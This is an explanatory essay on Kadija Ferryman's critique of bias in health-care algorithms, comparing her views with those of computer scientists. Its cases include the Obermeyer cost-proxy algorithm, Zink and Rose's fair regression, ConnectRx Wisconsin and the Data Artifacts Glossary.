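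Other interviewees in 2017 worried about what institutions might do to people at high risk. The bioethicist Lisa Parker noted that American employers already offered insurance discounts to workers who reduced their health risks, and thought government plans could easily adopt similar incentives. Ferryman and Pitcan saw this as a possible first step toward penalties. A federal law restricts discrimination based on genetic information, but it doesn't cover life insurance.

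Arthur Caplan, another bioethicist, thought treatments aimed at individuals would lead people to blame them for their disease. He complained that people look for obesity genes instead of restricting sugary drinks. The lawyer Shawneequa Callier was more hopeful, because data on air, water and housing could help a community see what it needs to change. Both views are forecasts, and the study has no data on which was more accurate.

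### Regulation

Ferryman wants regulators to look for unequal effects before and after a tool goes on sale. *Addressing health disparities in the Food and Drug Administration's artificial intelligence* (Ferryman, 2020) applied this idea to a framework the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed for medical software that uses machine learning. Checks after the sale matter because a company's own tests can't show who will get treatment in an understaffed clinic. According to the AMA's *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*, the agency's discussion paper didn't contain the word "bias".

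The rules have since moved closer to her position, at least on paper. Ferryman and Kane report that the FDA's latest guidance covers AI bias and the importance of representative data, but not how costs might affect the testing or monitoring of a tool. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act outlaws discrimination in health care, including by clinical algorithms. In May 2026, however, Ferryman and Kane warned that the Trump administration might not enforce it. They cited staff changes at the health department and the administration's view that diversity, equity and inclusion efforts are unlawful.

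Even an enforced rule could disadvantage poor hospitals, which have fewer of the computers and experts needed to check their algorithms for discrimination. One of the 22 health equity professionals whom Ferryman and Kane interviewed also warned that stricter regulation could raise prices, and poorer hospitals might then be unable to afford the fairer tools.

Ferryman and Kane propose a national coalition of developers, health systems, patient groups and researchers that would set standards, certify tools that reduce disparities and press for public investment in hospitals with little money. Companies would pay to use its resources. Ferryman and Kane acknowledge that they don't explain how to build or test a fairer algorithm, and that their sample leans toward academics because Ferryman recruited from her own network.

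### Does upstream work improve health?

Ferryman's 2022 review recommends involving marginalized groups while a tool is being designed, so that it needs less fixing later. One of the studies she cites to show the value of her frame is about stereotype threat, the stress of feeling that others may judge you by a stereotype. She says the study shows how affirming patients' values may help them take their medication, but she cites the protocol for a trial on high blood pressure, which describes a plan and can't show that the method works.

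Ferryman's main example is from Wisconsin, where she says Lisa Peyton-Caire, who runs the Foundation for Black Women's Wellness, created "an advisory group of 300 Black women" to advise health systems and Epic, a major vendor of electronic health records. Peyton-Caire and Stevenson (2021) give a slightly different account. They describe nine months of surveys and group discussions with 300 mostly Black female participants, who named racism as the greatest risk to their health and their babies, but they don't mention advice to Epic.

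Peyton-Caire spoke at Epic's sessions on Black maternal health, according to the company's *Shining a Spotlight on Black Maternal Health* (2019). Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic creating tool to disrupt racial disparity in birth outcomes* reported that Epic was developing software with the Dane County Health Council, her foundation's partner. That work led to ConnectRx Wisconsin, which started in 2022. It runs on Epic's tools, according to Public Health Madison & Dane County's *Dane County Health Council and partners launch ConnectRx Wisconsin*.

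Clinics use a questionnaire in the health record to ask pregnant patients about housing, food, transport and money. Community health workers then find help for those who need it, and doulas, who support women through pregnancy and birth, assist the patients at highest risk. The health workers also add what they learn to the record. In the Wisconsin Partnership Program's *Improving Health for Mothers and Babies Through Care Coordination and Connection*, one worker recalls a patient who wasn't taking her insulin because she had no refrigerator to keep it in. Without that note, a doctor or a developer might think she had simply ignored instructions.

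The results so far are encouraging but not conclusive. United Way of Dane County's *From Pilot to Proof* (2026), a press release from the program's partners, reports 515 births, with 94% of participants' babies reaching a healthy gestational age and 93% a healthy weight. But Wisconsin Partnership Program's *Improving Birth Outcomes for Black Families through Community-Clinic Collaborations*, a report from one of the funders, gives the same percentages for the 332 births that doulas attended, so these figures may not describe everyone in the program.

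University of Wisconsin researchers also compared more than 350 participants' births with others in a set of over 31,000. Women who enrolled in the first trimester had less than half the rate of premature birth of Black patients outside the program. But women who sign up early may differ from those who don't, and United Way of Dane County acknowledges that some of the findings aren't statistically significant. The partners also link longer participation to better outcomes, but a premature birth shortens the time a woman can spend in the program while pregnant, which may partly explain the link.

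If ConnectRx does prevent premature births, the doulas and housing help may contribute more than the software. To test Ferryman's claim about design, researchers would have to compare a tool that Black women helped shape with one they didn't, in clinics that offer the same support.

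## Where does she agree with computer scientists, and where does she part from them?

Statisticians and computer scientists routinely make comparisons like that, and Ferryman has often written with them. Their fullest joint statement is the 2021 review *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*. Her five co-authors come from computer science and statistics, so the review doesn't represent her position alone.

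### Five stages of a model

Chen and colleagues look for injustice at each of five stages of a medical model, from choosing a problem to using the model in a clinic. Their running example is maternal mortality, which is three times as high for Black mothers as for white mothers in the United States.

The trouble starts with the choice of research problems, and maternal deaths have received too little study. Funding can also be uneven. The National Institutes of Health spends 3.4 times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white people, as on sickle cell disease, which is similarly severe. During data collection, the quality of records may depend on the hospital. About 75% of Black women give birth in hospitals that mainly serve Black patients, and complications are more common there. Under privacy rules, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds a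 county's figures for a disease that caused fewer than ten deaths there, which makes it harder to learn why mothers die.

In outcome definition, developers decide what the model will predict. A general list of maternal complications might leave out conditions that matter especially for Black mothers, such as fibroids. During algorithm development, they might wrongly expect income and neighborhood to explain the difference in deaths. Black mothers in the wealthiest parts of Brooklyn have worse outcomes than white, Hispanic and Asian mothers in the poorest parts. Chen and colleagues think societal bias is the likely reason, and a model may be unable to account for it. Good care can also lead a model to underestimate a patient's risk. In one well-known case, models predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

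The last stage comes after deployment. If a hospital with many Black patients relies on a biased risk score, it may automate decisions that disadvantage Black mothers.

The review makes both technical and social recommendations. The technical ones include correcting biased labels and auditing a finished model group by group. The social ones are that developers should work with people who know the needs of underserved patients, and should ask whether to build the model at all. In one of the review's success stories, California reduced racial disparities in severe bleeding after birth without needing machine learning. Staff weighed the blood-soaked sponges so that they judged every woman's blood loss in the same way. Chen and colleagues suggest that models could help by recommending similarly consistent rules.

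### A fix that worked on its own terms

The review's best evidence for technical methods is the insurance example from Zink and Rose's *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (2019). Many American insurance markets pay insurers more for members who are likely to be expensive, using a formula that predicts each member's spending from age, sex and diagnoses.

Zink and Rose fitted a standard formula to the records of 100,000 people. Those with a mental illness or substance use disorder cost $11,520 a year on average, and the formula fell short by $1,872. The researchers then refitted it with one added condition:

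minimize the sum of (actual spending − predicted spending)²

subject to: average predicted spending in the group = average actual spending in the group.

When they tested the new formula on people they hadn't used to fit it, the shortfall was only $46, an improvement of 98%. The new formula explained slightly less of the variation in spending between people than the standard one did (12.4% versus 12.9%).

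The method suits this problem because the formula has to predict spending. But Zink and Rose acknowledge that their fairness measures rely on the spending data being unbiased. If people with addictions cost little because they can't get treatment, an accurate formula will give insurers little money to treat them. Someone also has to choose which groups to protect, and Zink and Rose warn that the choice may favor large groups with well-funded advocates. They didn't test whether insurers would treat members better once the payments were right.

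### The health-cost algorithm

Ferryman describes an algorithm that used accurate data but underrated Black patients' needs. Her example closely matches an algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in 2019 in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Health systems used that algorithm to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. Industry estimates suggest that health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

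The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' later health and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the program. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

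The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted patients' costs for the next year as a proxy for their need, which is harder to measure. It predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so a developer who checked calibration by race would have found little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, though more emergency care and dialysis. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' need even when it predicted their costs accurately.

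To see how much the choice of proxy mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label, the outcome a model learns to predict.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
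| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It was better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding those with high costs.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With a label that combined health and costs, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues were still working with the company on a version it could roll out.

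### Who can claim the repair?

The diagnosis arguably came from the kind of approach Ferryman takes. The cost predictions looked fair, so finding the bias required someone to suspect that spending might differ between equally sick people. Obermeyer and colleagues drew on research going back at least two decades showing that less money is spent on Black patients with the same needs. They discuss causes such as poor access to transport and Black patients' distrust of a medical system that had mistreated them. They also say that producing a better label takes a deep understanding of the field.

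Computer scientists can fairly answer that the proof of the fault was quantitative. Researchers in medicine, public health and a business school found it by comparing scores with health data, and the repair kept the manufacturer's sample, inputs and training process. Human judgment helped much less than the repair. Doctors could consider patients with lower scores for the program, but 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

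The new label did not change the $1,801 difference in spending. It also depends on diagnoses, so it would miss undiagnosed illnesses, as in the multiple sclerosis example. The 84% describes a gap in scores, and the researchers didn't measure whether the change improved anyone's health.

Sometimes the more useful fix is outside the software. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) describes a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments. Removing personal details didn't make the model fair, because it still used past absences. Some patients may have missed those appointments because they couldn't afford transport or childcare. Offering help with needs like these reduced missed appointments by an average of 9% across 12 clinics.

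### Where they part

A computer scientist might reasonably count the new label as a success because the model now ranks patients much more fairly. Ferryman's main concern is the health system. If Black patients still get less care for the same illness, the better model has removed one obstacle but not the inequity. Neither judgment is wrong, but a hospital that reports only the model's improvement may stop looking for the cause of the unequal care.

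They also differ over who should do this work. Chen and colleagues want diverse teams that consult patients, staff and outside experts, but they write that responsibility "begins with technical researchers". Ferryman would include social scientists and historians in the team. In her University of Oslo essay, she also wants the team to consider whose values and experiences shape the analysis, which is harder than asking for advice on a dataset.

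Ferryman wants to drop the phrase "biased datasets." In *AI for health*, the machine learning researcher Varoquaux (2025) makes a partly similar argument, that there is no absolute notion of unbiased data, only data that suit a particular goal. This fits the health-cost case well, since the same spending records were good for predicting costs and bad for predicting need. Varoquaux keeps the word "bias" but ties it to how the data are used. His version is easier for a developer choosing a label to apply than Ferryman's, but it gives a hospital less reason to ask why spending was unequal.

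The word "artifact" has changed meaning even within Ferryman's joint work. In the 2021 review, a margin note defines a data artifact as "a flaw in data" caused by equipment, techniques or conditions. In the 2023 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, she and her co-authors treat artifacts as evidence about society, as she had already done in the Oslo essay, dated February 2022 on the university's website. Both meanings can apply to the same number. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, can read too high on dark skin. The reading is a flaw, and it is also evidence that manufacturers probably calibrated most of the devices on people with light skin.

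### Critics within computing

Ghassemi is a computer scientist and co-wrote both texts, so the disagreement isn't simply between disciplines. In *Machine learning and health need better values* (2022), she and Shakir Mohamed call health care a "sociotechnical environment". A sociotechnical approach treats a tool and the people, institutions and history around it as one system. Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues had made a related argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Computer scientists simplify a problem by drawing a boundary around the part they want to solve. If they draw it around the model alone, they can satisfy a fairness metric and still miss how people will act on the output. Ferryman had worked with boyd on the precision medicine study.

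Zink and Rose, whose constraint worked well, cite a similar warning from Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who argued in 2018 that judging methods on statistical grounds alone can cause harm. Zink and Rose agree that researchers should pay more attention to policy aims.

The computer scientist Matt Kusner and the statistician Joshua Loftus criticized several fairness metrics in a 2020 *Nature* article (included in Stoyanovich and Wood's New York University course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). One of these metrics requires equal true positive rates across groups. A lender could satisfy it by approving the same share of reliable borrowers with and without disabilities. But if job discrimination leaves fewer people with disabilities able to repay a loan, the metric won't show it. Ferryman makes the same kind of argument about unrecorded diagnoses.

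Kusner and Loftus propose causal models, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. For the health-cost algorithm, a modeler might draw an arrow from ethnicity to access to care and another from access to costs. Access may not appear in the data, but the modeler can still test how much the conclusions would change if it had a larger effect. Modelers usually can't tell from the data alone where the arrows belong, so Kusner and Loftus want social scientists to help. They also warn that if ethnicity influences nearly everything in the diagram, an algorithm may "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". This warning is very close to Ferryman's view. The main difference is that they want to build as much of the context as possible into the model, whereas she also treats that context as a reason to investigate the institution.

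### From argument to practice

The Data Artifacts Glossary is the most direct attempt to apply the artifact approach. Gameiro and colleagues, who do not include Ferryman, cite the 2023 article as its basis. The glossary is an online catalog of known problems in health datasets. Anyone can propose additions, which reviewers then check. Its pilot covers MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of more than 70,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital.

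According to one entry, Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received invasive ventilation less often than white patients who were about as sick. Another covers the pulse oximeter problem, for which Gameiro and colleagues suggest that a developer who needs oxygen levels could use arterial blood measurements instead. This is practical advice, but doctors don't draw arterial blood from everyone, so the developer would have to check who is missing from those measurements.

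The glossary has considerable limits. It depends on volunteers and can't offer a fix for every problem it lists. The pilot drew on published studies of the database, so it couldn't reveal problems nobody had studied. The team included clinicians, data scientists and lawyers, but its description of its members doesn't mention the historians or anthropologists Ferryman asks for. Gameiro and colleagues don't report testing whether developers who used the glossary built fairer models or whether patients benefited.

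El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the empty cell*, raise a similar concern about what they call "decontextualized data", meaning missing or inaccurate data used by people who don't know how the data came about. Their paper cites an earlier article by Ferryman on data colonialism and shares an author, Leo Anthony Celi, with the glossary, so the similarity isn't strong evidence that her ideas have spread widely.

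Their examples show why filling in missing data can mislead. In MIMIC-IV, staff measured blood sugar 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in white patients, even after researchers adjusted for how ill they were. Staff also measured it 8% more often in patients who spoke English than in those who didn't. A developer who took frequent testing as a sign of severe illness could be wrong about all these groups. Some people never reach the database. Black Americans whose hearts stop outside a hospital are less likely to be resuscitated and taken to one, and those who arrive may have fewer urgent treatments available. A model could attribute their lower survival to race, and doctors might then give up on treatment too early.

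El Mir and colleagues conclude that no amount of algorithmic refinement can make up for data that fail to capture their own context. The health-cost case suggests this is too strong. The new label removed most of the measured gap with the same sample and inputs, although recognizing the need for a new label took context. El Mir and colleagues don't test their proposals, which include giving communities more authority over what data researchers collect.

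### Cost, auditing and delay

Context takes time and money to gather, and a small hospital is unlikely to employ a historian to do it. Kusner and Loftus concede that needing this context makes causal models harder to build. Ferryman's answer, according to AuntMinnie, is to design for health equity from the start and rely less on audits of finished tools. The health-cost algorithm was already in use nationwide when researchers found the fault, and asking about spending at the design stage might have taken less time and money than finding it later.

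Sharing can also reduce the work, since other teams may not have to repeat one team's research on a dataset. Ferryman spoke favorably of the FAIR initiative, which aims to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. But she noted that it can conflict with the CARE principles, which Indigenous communities developed partly to keep control over their data. Gameiro and colleagues call checks on finished models costly and inefficient, but they don't compare the cost of those checks with that of their own approach.

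Context is also harder to audit than a metric, because historians may read the same records differently, while teams using the same data and definition should get the same true positive rate. In the same keynote, Ferryman called audits important and pointed imaging specialists to a tool for finding and reducing bias in medical image analysis. Chen and colleagues recommend datasheets that describe how data were collected and a written plan that states a model's goals before the analysis begins. An outsider could check both. Historical knowledge can also produce a claim that a metric can test, as it did with unequal spending. It is less clear how anyone would audit an answer to Ferryman's question about whose values shaped an analysis.

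Delay is the more serious worry. If the manufacturer had waited to change its label until it fully understood why spending differed, sick patients would have gone without extra help. Nothing Ferryman writes requires such a wait, and her own proposal for multiple sclerosis was a quick technical adjustment. Her position supports changing the label now and continuing to investigate the spending. But she doesn't say how much context is enough before a tool goes into use, which a developer with a deadline would need to know.
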